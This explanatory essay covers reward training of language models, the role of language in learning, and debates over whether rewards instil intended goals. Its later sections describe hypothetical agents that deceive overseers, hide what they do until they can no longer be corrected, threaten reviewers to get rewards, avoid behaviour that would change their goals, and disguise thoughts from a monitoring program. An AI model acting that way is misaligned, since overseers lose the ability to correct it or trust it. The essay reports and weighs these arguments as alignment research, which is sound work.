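If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all are in the right format, A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

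On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. In one answer it wrote "Wait, wait" and started again. The researchers had rewarded it only for being right, not for checking. Some of the improvement came suddenly when they doubled the maximum length of an answer.

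R1-Zero also had quirks, such as mixing Chinese and English in one answer. To make R1, the version meant for the public, DeepSeek added example answers in a conversational style and rewards based on people's preferences. R1 scored 83.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero, but did only slightly better on the AIME.

### Why "pure" reinforcement learning still depends on text

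DeepSeek calls this method "pure reinforcement learning", which is a fair description only of the stage after pretraining. The base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of maths and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this text contained many examples of reasoning, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, some of which were then rewarded. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

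The third step depends on the model already getting some answers right. If a model gets a question right 15.6% of the time, there is only about a 7% chance that all 16 of its answers are wrong. If it gets the question right once in a thousand tries, that chance is 98%. A model with no pretraining would practically never write a correct answer, so there would be nothing to reward.

The method also needs answers that a program can check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also avoided a second network to score the reasoning, because models in training tend to exploit such networks.

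### Does reward add abilities or bring out old ones?

If the base model could already solve a problem occasionally, rewards may only have made it succeed more often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its success rate on B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%, which makes the trained model much more useful. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

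To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers make n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt.

Yue and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition maths and tested it on 821 new problems.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
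|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same pattern appeared in larger models, in programming and in problems with pictures. In one comparison on 30 problems from the AIME, a math competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. It is also nearly impossible to pass a full set of programming tests by guessing.

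Later experiments have often had similar results. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its score by 2.1 percentage points when it had one attempt, but lowered its score from 66.7% to 63.3% when it had 64. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after reward training. The base model also solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts at each.

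Sometimes a model needs very little help to show an ability it already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) mentions a finding that starting an answer with a cue such as "Alright" gives one base model much of the benefit of reward training. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a maths model at random, and its score on a standard test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Random rewards did little for models from other families.

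### Evidence that reward can add something

Yue and colleagues trained this model for only 450 steps, whereas R1-Zero had more than 10,000. In response, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks in *ProRL* (2025). The trained model nearly always solved some puzzles that the starting model failed even with many attempts. However, the starting model had already been trained on worked solutions from R1, so this was not a test of reward added to ordinary text alone. During long training in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a model suddenly got worse at competitive programming, and the researchers had to reset part of the training procedure before it could improve again.

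*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) provides clearer evidence from a controlled experiment on an artificial task with five levels of difficulty. The base model solved no problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, the model reliably solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation for how reward could produce solutions the base model never found: reward improves the separate steps, which makes long chains of steps possible. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 44,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 95%, it will solve the long problem about one time in five. The complete solution is then new for practical purposes,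 even though the model could already do each step.

Knowing the steps of a task is not always enough for a model to learn from rewards. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small models on tasks that combined simple operations. Some of the models could perform every operation reliably but didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution and so never got a reward. A modest number of examples of combined solutions fixed this, and rewards then helped a lot.

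Qu concludes that the effect of rewards depends on what the base model can already do. If it sometimes solves the whole problem, rewards will mainly make it more reliable. If it knows the steps but can't combine them, rewards may teach it to combine them, provided it succeeds occasionally. If it doesn't know the steps, it probably needs examples first. The evidence is limited because it comes from small models and artificial tasks, but this account explains why careful experiments have reached opposite conclusions.

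*Ring-Zero* (2026) found signs of both effects in a much larger, trillion-parameter model. The share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy with one attempt kept rising. The researchers describe the early gains as new reasoning patterns that had been "dormant during pretraining", which sounds as much like bringing out an ability as adding one.

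Studies of the models' internals haven't settled the dispute either. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models change in nearly a straight line during reward training, and treats this as evidence that rewards only amplify abilities the models already have. But a model that changes in this way can still gain new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that appear only after training. One responds to the phrase "The final answer is" and another to "we can write", so some of them look more like habits of presentation than new mathematical abilities.

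Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Yue and colleagues admit that random typing would eventually produce any solution, so saying that a model could already solve a problem always means that it could do so within some number of attempts. A student who proves a theorem once in a thousand tries, and can't tell which try succeeded, has not mastered the proof. By this standard, rewards gave R1-Zero an important ability even if the base model could have found all its solutions by chance.

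AlphaZero shows that reward training can produce new strategies. But it had only the legal moves to choose from, and its search found better ones. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step and relies on pretraining to choose sensibly. Yue and colleagues think this reliance keeps the model close to what it already knows. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) likewise attributes new abilities to reward combined with search, interaction or new information, not to reward alone.

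Worked solutions can expand a model's abilities more directly than rewards can. Yue and colleagues also tested a small model that had learned to imitate solutions written by R1. It solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given. R1 had learned partly from rewards, so rewards can help produce knowledge that other models then learn from examples.

### Feedback in words

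Reward training often discards useful information. When a program fails to run, the computer produces an error message that identifies the faulty line, but a method like DeepSeek's reduces this message to a reward of zero.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language to improve a model's written instructions without changing its parameters. The model attempts a few tasks, and a language model reads the attempts, the scores and any written feedback, then suggests new instructions. If these work better on the same tasks, the method tests them on more. It keeps several versions that do best on different tasks, so that one early success doesn't end the search.

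In one task, the model had to find a second document to complete an answer. The original instructions just told it to write a search query. The improved ones explained that if the first document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

The table compares GEPA with reward training that used 24,000 attempts per task. Both started with Qwen3 8B, a fairly small model. The scores are percentages.

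| Task | At the start | After reward training | With GEPA | Attempts GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Getting help without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
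| Other maths problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA did better than reward training on five of the six tasks, with far fewer attempts. It used most of those attempts only to compare versions of the prompt, and needed at most 737 to learn from. Reward training did better on the AIME, perhaps because a few paragraphs of advice can't replace practice at hard maths.

These results show that a learner that understands language can get much more from each attempt if it can find out why the attempt failed. They don't isolate the effect of words, because GEPA changed the instructions while reward training changed the model. GEPA also still used scores to decide which advice to keep, and reward training might have caught up if it had been given millions of attempts, as R1-Zero was.

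Instructions written for one model can also help another. Instructions that GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points.

Written feedback can also change the model itself. In 2026, Jonas Hübotter and his colleagues had a model attempt a problem and then showed it feedback, such as an error message. Seeing the feedback changed the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its first attempt. They trained it to give those new probabilities without seeing the feedback, so that one message could correct many choices. In their tests on science, programming and the use of software tools, the model needed fewer attempts than when it learned from success and failure alone. The method works only if the model can already understand the feedback, as with the coach's advice in the sliding puzzle.

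### Playing a game with and without advice

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) measured how much words help people by having 120 people play simple video games. The games showed only coloured squares, and players had to work out the rules. A third of the players had no help, a third read advice from an earlier player, and the rest read advice from a computer model that had learned the game.

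Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25. Advice from the model helped at least as much. In four of the games, people and models that had read a warning about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. Advice helped little in games that depended on quick reactions.

About one message in nine contained a mistake. One player read a false warning that green squares were dangerous and avoided them for the first three rounds, while other players touched them five times on average in those rounds. A false warning is hard to correct because the person who believes it avoids the experience that would disprove it. Punishment has the same drawback. Byrnes's camper, for example, might stop opening his eyes.

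The computer model worked out the rules from experience and advice together, using Bayes' rule:

P(rules | experience, advice) ∝ P(experience | rules) × P(advice | rules) × P(rules)

A language model estimated P(advice | rules), the probability that someone who believed those rules would write that advice. This method treats words much as the sign-reader in the dog's garden treats praise. Advice from people cut the model's median number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.25.

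A standard reinforcement learner, by contrast, didn't complete a single level in ten lives. This comparison is rather unfair, because the researchers had given their own model a list of the kinds of rule a game might have. Another experiment is a better test of what words add. Ten copies of the model played one after another, and each had only two lives before writing advice for the next. Later copies did better than the first in all eight of the ten games that the first did not already play well. Two games had occasional setbacks. In one, which was about combining objects, a wrong push could block even a player who knew all the rules. In the other, a fast-paced game with two workable strategies, the advice described only one, which could keep later copies from trying the other.

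### Is language only for communication?

The players in that experiment already knew English, so the experiment can't show whether language had made them better thinkers. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) argues that it had, because a vocabulary is a collection of useful ideas that many generations have tested and passed on. Hardly anyone could invent exact numbers alone, but children get them ready-made when they learn to count. A learner with only rewards would have to rediscover each of these ideas.

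Several kinds of evidence support this. The Nicaraguan homesigners struggled with exact numbers above three. People learn a new category more easily if it has a name. Some people who lose language after a stroke have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks share a colour. Strokes can damage more than language, but healthy people also get worse at learning rules when another task keeps them from using words.

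In 2024, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued instead that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought doesn't depend on it. In brain scans, the areas that respond to sentences show little activity when people do arithmetic or think about what others believe. Some people with severe language loss can still do both, like the man who passed false-belief tests after his stroke.

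Lupyan and colleagues reply that a person can need language to learn a skill but not to use it afterwards. For example, someone who learned arithmetic through number words may no longer use the brain's language areas to do it. This seems right, and it makes the two positions more compatible than they first appear.

Lupyan and colleagues also see the success of language models as evidence for their view. A network with no special machinery for grammar learned to write fluently by predicting text, and in the process learned to draw inferences and solve many kinds of problem. This shows that a learner can acquire grammar without being rewarded for its sentences, which counts against Skinner's account as a general theory of how language must be learned. It also weakens the argument that only a learner with inborn grammar could succeed.

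But it doesn't show that children learn the same way. DeepSeek's base model was trained on the equivalent of about 11 trillion words. A person listening sixteen hours a day at normal speaking speed would need about 200,000 years to hear that many. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of this, with the help of a body, inborn rewards and people who respond. Language models work without whatever lets children learn from so few words, so studying them can't reveal what it is.

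It is also unclear whether the models' abilities come from language itself. Their training text is also the largest record of what people know, and a similar amount of knowledge in another form might have worked too. Lupyan and colleagues suggest comparing models trained on language with models trained only on other data. They expect the models trained without language to do much of what animals can do but to struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds. A fair test would be hard to design. Videos could supply wordless data, for example, but the people who filmed them chose what was worth showing.

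## Arguments about whether rewards can instil goals

A boy takes his sister's sweets and his mother punishes him. He may learn that stealing is wrong, or only that he shouldn't get caught. Either lesson will make him leave the sweets alone while she is watching, so she can't tell which one he has learned. He may also have learned to do what his mother says, which is the third possibility in the table.

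| Situation | "Stealing is wrong" | "Don't get caught" | "Do what Mum says" |
|---|---|---|---|
| His mother is watching | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them |
| She will count the sweets later | Leaves them | Leaves them | Leaves them |
| Nobody will ever know | Leaves them | Takes them | Leaves them |
| She tells him to take them | Leaves them | Takes them | Takes them |

Philosophers call this problem *underdetermination*. Let T be the set of situations that come up in training, and let π_G(s) be what a learner with goal G does in situation s. If

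π_G(s) = π_H(s) for every s in T,

then goals G and H earn exactly the same reward in training, whatever the reward function is. If training leaves n yes/no choices untested, 2ⁿ patterns of behaviour fit the rewards equally well. With 20 untested choices, that is more than a million. Most of these patterns are bizarre, such as stealing only on Tuesdays, and no child would learn them. So something other than the rewards must make a learner favour some goals over others.

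His mother could test the last row of the table by telling him to take the sweets. The third row is harder, because she can't punish a theft she doesn't know about. Byrnes makes the same point about machines in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. Punishing an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught lying, though it sounds much better, because only detected lies lead to punishment. The boy's mother could pretend to go out and then watch him through the window, but this would work only until he learned to check the window.

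### Why children might internalise a rule

Most children seem to acquire some real aversion to stealing. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, discussed online whether an AI would do the same. Yudkowsky expects powerful AI to kill everyone unless people solve this kind of problem first.

Alexander suggested that ordinary learning could explain why children keep following a rule even when they could get away with breaking it. A five-year-old tries out both "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught". He is bad at judging when he is safe, so the second rule keeps getting him into trouble and he settles on the first. Suppose a biscuit is worth 1 to him and a punishment −4. If he gets caught half the times he thinks he is safe, stealing at those moments earns him −1 on average, while never stealing earns 0. By fifteen he might get caught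 only one time in ten, so stealing would earn +0.6 on average, but he never finds this out because he no longer tries it.

If this is right, developers might make an AI honest by training it while it is still bad at deceiving them. But the AI would stay honest only if it stopped experimenting.

Yudkowsky thinks children internalise rules because of machinery they are born with. He compares this to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold triggers the change, but the instructions for making fur are in the genes, and an animal without those genes would just get cold. In the same way, punishment may build a conscience only out of parts that evolution has already supplied. As evidence, he cites the Soviet Union's failure to raise a new kind of human being, and the finding that people solve a logic puzzle more easily when it is about catching cheats. Neither is very strong evidence,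 because the Soviet project was not a controlled experiment and psychologists have proposed other explanations for the puzzle result.

Alexander then asked why engineers couldn't copy the machinery. Yudkowsky replied that evolution and AI training search for solutions in very different ways. He guesses that only about 7.5 megabytes of the human genome describe how to wire a brain, so evolution had to make small changes to what was already there. For example, a brain that predicts other people by imagining itself in their place needs only a small change to feel some of their pain. AI developers use *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts all of a network's parameters to improve its score. The network can be far larger than 7.5 megabytes, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect gradient descent to find the same solution.

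One possible reply is that a language model gets many of the parts from human writing, in which people often condemn thefts that nobody saw. Such writing would give the model the idea that stealing is wrong in itself, but perhaps not the motive to act on it.

Yudkowsky thinks reward could instil the right goal under some conditions. He imagines training an AI to play Minecraft, with a reward for each type of achievement. If the reward covered everything the developers wanted, and the AI only ever met the sort of situations it had trained on, training would remove any other tendency that affected its play. T, as defined above, would then contain every situation that matters. The AI would also have to be no more intelligent than a human, and unable to do any harm while it learned. Yudkowsky worries that the most important tasks do not meet these conditions.

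### Does a reward-trained agent want reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people often confuse what reward does with what the agent wants. Reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. In the rule for updating values, the reward r is a number that changes the learner's estimates, and the learner doesn't need to represent it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens habits involving them. The robot may never form the goal of getting someone to press the button.

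By the same reasoning, what the boy learns depends partly on what he was thinking when he left the sweets. If he imagined his sister crying, his mother's praise will strengthen his habit of thinking about his sister, but if he left them because he heard his mother on the stairs, it will strengthen his habit of listening for footsteps. So Turner's argument makes it less certain that an agent will become obsessed with its reward, but no more certain that it will learn the intended goal.

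Byrnes also thinks an agent need not want its reward signal, but he expects the problem to get worse with time. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes an agent with two learning processes, one that learns facts about the world and one that adjusts the agent's desires to match its rewards. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires fit the reward function, including any mistakes in it. If the agent can get rewards by threatening the people who give them, it will eventually discover this and come to like making threats.

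An agent can avoid having its goals changed by a reward if it never tries the rewarded behaviour. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes. An agent that understood its own training could protect its goals in the same way. This would be good if the agent already had the goals its developers intended, but otherwise it would stop them from correcting the agent's goals.

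Developers could also stop adjusting the agent's desires at some point. The agent would then have to apply its old desires to things it had never encountered, and Byrnes doubts it would do so as the developers hoped.

### Do developers have more control than parents?

If the result depends on what the learner was thinking, being able to look inside the learner should help. AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made this part of their case for optimism in a 2023 essay. They put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%.

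Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes much of Pope and Belrose's argument. They argue that parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, yet most people turn out reasonably kind. Developers, by contrast, can read and change every parameter of an AI, choose everything it sees, erase its memory, and repeat the same test as often as they like.

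Pope and Belrose also respond to underdetermination by arguing that two goals can earn the same rewards in training without being equally efficient. If an AI behaves well but is secretly planning to kill people, it must use part of its network for the plan, and that part could be doing something useful instead. Gradient descent should therefore dismantle the plan even if nobody notices it.

This may be true of an elaborate plot that the AI keeps running constantly. It is less convincing for a goal like "don't get caught", because many innocent tasks also require an AI to predict what people will notice. Using that skill to deceive them could take very little extra computation.

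Byrnes also objects that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains removing it. He argues that being able to read a network's parameters is very different from understanding them, and that it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana". He adds that if an agent keeps learning while it works, even the repeated tests become less useful, because the agent is no longer quite the one the developers tested.

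Byrnes mainly objects that the essay assumes future AI will resemble today's language models. If future AI does resemble them, he finds much of the essay's optimism plausible, along with some more pessimistic arguments. Belrose replied that the essay's argument applies to any system whose developers can adjust its parameters directly. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* raises a different worry, that a mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI could be fatal, leaving nobody to retrain it.

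Pope and Yudkowsky also disagree about evolution. Yudkowsky treats it as the main precedent for training a mind with a single measure of success. Evolution selected for offspring but produced people who want many other things. According to a summary of *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope thinks AI should acquire several general goals, as people do, and points out that human data contains many examples of how this happens. This reply is sensible if developers would be satisfied with an AI that had a human-like mixture of goals, but it is less helpful if they need one particular goal.

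### Controlling rewards and controlling the reward function

Byrnes thinks parents shape their children's goals less than Pope and Belrose imply. Parents control praise and sweets but not the child's inborn reward function, and a child who enjoys being defiant may even enjoy a scolding. Byrnes says that crediting parents for their children's kindness is almost as absurd as crediting them for their children's four-chambered hearts. He accepts that parents can do great harm, for example by isolating or starving a child. The comparison with hearts seems too strong, since parents clearly pass on languages and religions, but these might depend less on rewards than character does.

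Inborn rewards also help explain why species with similar brains want different things. Asterisk suggests that beavers may find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while young squirrels pay attention to acorns.

Developers of reward-trained agents are in the position of evolution rather than parents, because they write the reward function. This gives them a lot of power over what the agents pursue. Byrnes points out that if AlphaZero's designers had swapped its rewards for winning and losing, it would have become superhuman at losing. The hard part is working out which rewards would produce an agent that cares about people.

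Some people care about others, so some combination of rewards and experience must be able to produce this. But Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code, and nobody knows what those lines are. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he still calls this an unsolved problem.

In their essay on the "era of experience", Silver and Sutton propose an alternative in which an agent's rewards come from measurements of the world, and users' reactions determine which measurements matter. If a user wanted to get fitter, the agent's reward might depend on their heart rate, sleep and step count. The reward function would change if the results annoyed the user.

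Byrnes calls this analysis of reward functions "cursory and flawed". An agent rewarded when people look happy could force them to look happy, and an agent rewarded for good reviews could threaten the reviewers. Reweighting the measurements doesn't help if the agent can exploit all of them. He challenges readers to write a reward function for human well-being so that he can explain how an agent would abuse it.

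In defence of Silver and Sutton, users would probably complain long before an agent started threatening them, and developers already use complaints to fix faulty rewards. Byrnes agrees that this works with present agents. But an agent that can plan well enough will see that people might correct it, and may hide what it is doing until they no longer can. His challenge shows that listening to complaints isn't enough if the agent can influence who complains, though it doesn't prove that every reward function would encourage such behaviour.

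### Rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking

Byrnes thinks a safe reward function would have to respond to an agent's thoughts as well as its behaviour. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he imagines a supernatural being offering him a button. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he can never meet and prevent 100,000 people from catching HIV. He presses it. The offers get worse each day, and by the tenth, pressing the button would destroy a planet of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea, so he refuses, even though nobody would ever know.

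He compares this with an agent whose rewards depend only on what people can observe. The agent breaks a small rule without getting caught, benefits from it and learns that it can gain by breaking rules in secret. It then breaks bigger rules.

Byrnes refuses because merely thinking about the aliens' suffering is unpleasant, like stubbing a toe. In effect, his brain punishes him for the thought. An inborn reward like this could punish the boy when nobody was watching, which his mother could not do.

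Byrnes hypothesises that the brain does this with simple inborn detectors for faces, voices and human touch, which train another circuit to recognise people. Asterisk describes the superior colliculus, which could contribute, as a mostly innate visual system separate from the one that learns. On Byrnes's account, the trained circuit changes only when real people are present, but it also responds when someone merely thinks about a person. People would then learn compassion around others without unlearning it when they are alone.

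He admits that the hypothesis needs much more evidence. He also says that rewards for thoughts are necessary but not sufficient. Curiosity is an example of such a reward, and he thinks it makes an agent's goals harder to control.

People can avoid thoughts they find unpleasant, as many avoid thinking about the suffering behind cheap clothes or meat. An agent could learn to do the same. If developers used a program to recognise bad thoughts, the agent might also learn to think them in a form the program missed.

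If Byrnes is right about these inborn rewards, they also distort people's expectations of AI. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he suggests that people see callous exploitation of others as an anomaly, when it could be the default for a mind without such rewards.

### Rewarding the means as if they were the end

Rewards can also go wrong when they don't distinguish what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant trying to help her would need to know which, because in the second case it should look for a healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that confusing means with ends can be disastrous.

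Their proof uses an agent that moves between three states, which one can picture as staying at home, packing a suitcase and being on holiday. A day at home is worth 0, a day of packing −1 and a day on holiday 20. Each holiday lasts one day, and the agent then waits 98 days on average before it can pack again. Going on holiday whenever possible therefore earns an average of 19 every 100 days, or 0.19 a day.

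Now suppose the designer sees how keen people are to pack and gives the agent +1 for each day of packing. A full cycle would earn 21 in 100 days, or 0.21 a day. But the agent can earn 1 a day by packing forever, so it never goes on holiday. Its true reward is then −1 a day, the worst possible result. With these numbers, any packing reward above about 0.2 has this effect.

This mistake can also arise unintentionally when a program learns its reward function from people's preferences between short clips. The program is designed on the assumption that people judge only what happens in the clips, but they may also consider what is likely to happen next. For example, they may favour a clip that ends with somebody packing because a holiday will follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge in this way, and the clips show single steps from the same starting point, the program learns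 the *value* of each state and treats it as the reward. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this reward packs for ever.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make the mistake dangerous. The agent can't often return to what is really worth having, and it can easily stay in a state that is unpleasant but promising. They have proved the result only for their small example, and they say their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real cases.

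The remedy for positive reward cycles also works here when the rewards are written by hand. If the designer rewards *changes* in how promising the situation is, an agent gains nothing by continuing to pack. But someone must know which of the things people choose are only means to an end, and people's choices alone may not show this.

### Is language necessary?

The simplest way to find out why Alice eats vegetables is to ask her. LaCroix thinks people need language to share complicated values with artificial agents, just as they do with each other, and he gives two arguments.

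The first argument comes from economics. In a *principal-agent problem*, one party, such as an employer, gives a task to another, whose interests may be different. LaCroix argues that the real cause of the trouble is missing information, not the conflict of interests. In the standard model, an employer who knew everything the employee knew could write a contract that made the employee do exactly what the employer wanted. And a shared interest isn't enough for success when information is missing. Suppose two people both win a prize if one of them guesses which number from one to ten the other has chosen. They want the same thing but will fail nine times out of ten. Language can supply the missing information in as much detail as anyone needs.

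LaCroix accepts that one can question how well this model fits real life. The contract works only if the employer can enforce it, and an agent much more capable than its owner might ignore it. Language also lets people lie. In one of LaCroix's examples, a job applicant knows more about their skills than the employer does. The employer can ask, but the least skilled applicants have the most to gain from lying. Talking solves the guessing game because the players already want the same thing, and it helps much less when their goals conflict.

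In his second argument, LaCroix compares goals with the rules in early AI programs. Programmers had to write a rule for every case, and the programs failed whenever something unexpected happened. Modern systems learn how to act, but developers still fix the objective in advance, so he expects the objective to fail in unexpected situations too. He thinks people need a flexible way to tell an agent what they want, especially since people's values change.

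One alternative to language is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches what people do and works out what reward function would explain it. LaCroix objects that the method wrongly assumes people always act in the best way for their goals, and that it can't resolve the ambiguity of behaviour. He compares this ambiguity to Wittgenstein's puzzle that any set of examples fits more than one rule. That puzzle applies to words too, so language also leaves some ambiguity, though it narrows the possibilities much faster than behaviour does. The boy has heard "stealing" used for taking sweets and bicycles, but those examples don't determine whether the word covers copying a film.

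A fixed objective can also allow for changing tasks if it refers to language. An agent whose objective was to follow its user's instructions could get a new task every minute. This supports LaCroix's view that language is useful, but it weakens his comparison with the old programs. His more modest claim, that language is highly valuable for sharing goals, is easier to defend than the claim that it is necessary.

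LaCroix doesn't think language models solve the problem, because he regards their output as literally meaningless. But he also says his arguments require no more than a *functional* understanding of language, which means using it in the right way. Models that turn a page of instructions into working software seem to have a good deal of this understanding. If so, his thesis no longer counts against them, though he stresses that language is not sufficient.

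### From abilities to goals

The evidence from children suggests that human-like intelligence depends heavily on language and other people. Drawing conclusions about goals from this evidence requires a further premise, as does drawing the opposite conclusions from the view that reward is enough.

| Inference | Further premise |
|---|---|
| Reward can produce intelligence, so it can instil the intended goal | The rewards favour the intended goal over every other goal that fits the training |
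| Reward can't produce intelligence, so it can't instil goals | Choosing a goal takes as much information as building an ability |
| Intelligence needs language, so goals are easy to instil | The learner adopts the goals that people describe to it |
| Intelligence needs other people, so the learner will pick up unwanted goals | Learning from people passes on their aims as well as their knowledge |

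Underdetermination threatens the first premise, and a more intelligent learner doesn't make that premise any truer. The second premise is probably false. Like the child who knew ten poems, a learner that already understood ten possible goals might need only four yes/no answers to identify the right one. But the rewards would still have to distinguish between those goals, and no number of punishments will separate "stealing is wrong" from "don't get caught" if both lead to the same behaviour whenever anyone is watching.

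With language, trainers can cover cases that punishment can't. The boy's mother can say, "Leave them alone even when nobody is looking," which covers the third row of the table without her having to catch him first. But a boy who cares only about getting caught will understand the instruction perfectly and agree to it, just as a good con artist understands honesty very well. He learns from it what his mother wants, but he may not come to want it too.

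People seem to adopt some of what others tell and show them, as overimitation suggests. If so, they will also adopt things that nobody meant to teach. A boy may hear his mother's rule about stealing but also see her take pens home from the office, and his friends have rules of their own. Similarly, a language model's training text includes advice from both honest and dishonest people.

Byrnes doubts that an agent trained only by reward would pick up goals from watching people. If it sees a man queuing for ice cream, it learns that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants some. Pretraining a language model is different, because the model's prediction of what a person would write next is also what it writes. Byrnes points out that such a model has no clear separation between expecting a word and wanting to write it.

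The hope and the fear about social learning therefore depend on much the same premise, that a learner tends to take on the aims of the people it learns from. If it does, trainers can instil goals by explanation and example, but they have to worry about everyone else it has learned from. If it doesn't, it won't pick up the aims of either the swindlers or its trainers. Its goals will then depend on the reward function, and it will understand people well enough to exploit any mistake in that function.

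## Evidence on which goals rewards produce, in people and in models

One way to find out what a reward has taught is to stop giving it and watch what the learner does. Psychologists have done this with children since the 1970s, and AI researchers now run similar tests on language models.

### Children who drew for a certificate

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) picked 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some a "Good Player" certificate for drawing a picture. Others drew without a promise and got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. A week or two later, the pens were back in the classroom with no certificates on offer, and observers recorded who used them.

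| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected a certificate | 8.6% |
| Got one as a surprise | 18.1% |
| Got nothing | 16.7% |

The children who got the certificate as a surprise drew about as much as those who got nothing, so the difference came from expecting it. Lepper and his colleagues thought that a child who draws to get a certificate starts to see drawing as a way of getting certificates, and so has less reason to draw when there aren't any.

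The simple rule for updating values doesn't predict this. If drawing is worth 1 to a child and a certificate adds another 1, the value of drawing should climb towards 2 while the child receives certificates, then fall back to 1, but no lower, when they stop.

Edward Deci had reported a similar effect in 1971 with students he paid to solve puzzles. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a commentary on his work, says that behaviourist theories could not easily explain play and exploration, which seem to need no external reward. Psychologists call the motivation for such activities *intrinsic*, and motivation that depends on pay or prizes *extrinsic*.

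Reviewers later disagreed about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards don't usually reduce intrinsic motivation. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 and concluded that prizes and payments usually do. In their analysis, a reward for simply doing a task reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.4 standard deviations, which puts a typical rewarded person below about 65% of unrewarded people. Praise increased that time, at least in students.

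The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cameron and Pierce included dull tasks, which people had little interest in to begin with, and averaged the effects of praise and prizes together. They also found that praise helped and that expecting a prize just for taking part did harm. These findings are consistent with the children who kept eating a vegetable after getting stickers for tasting it, since they had disliked the vegetable and the stickers had no enjoyment to undermine.

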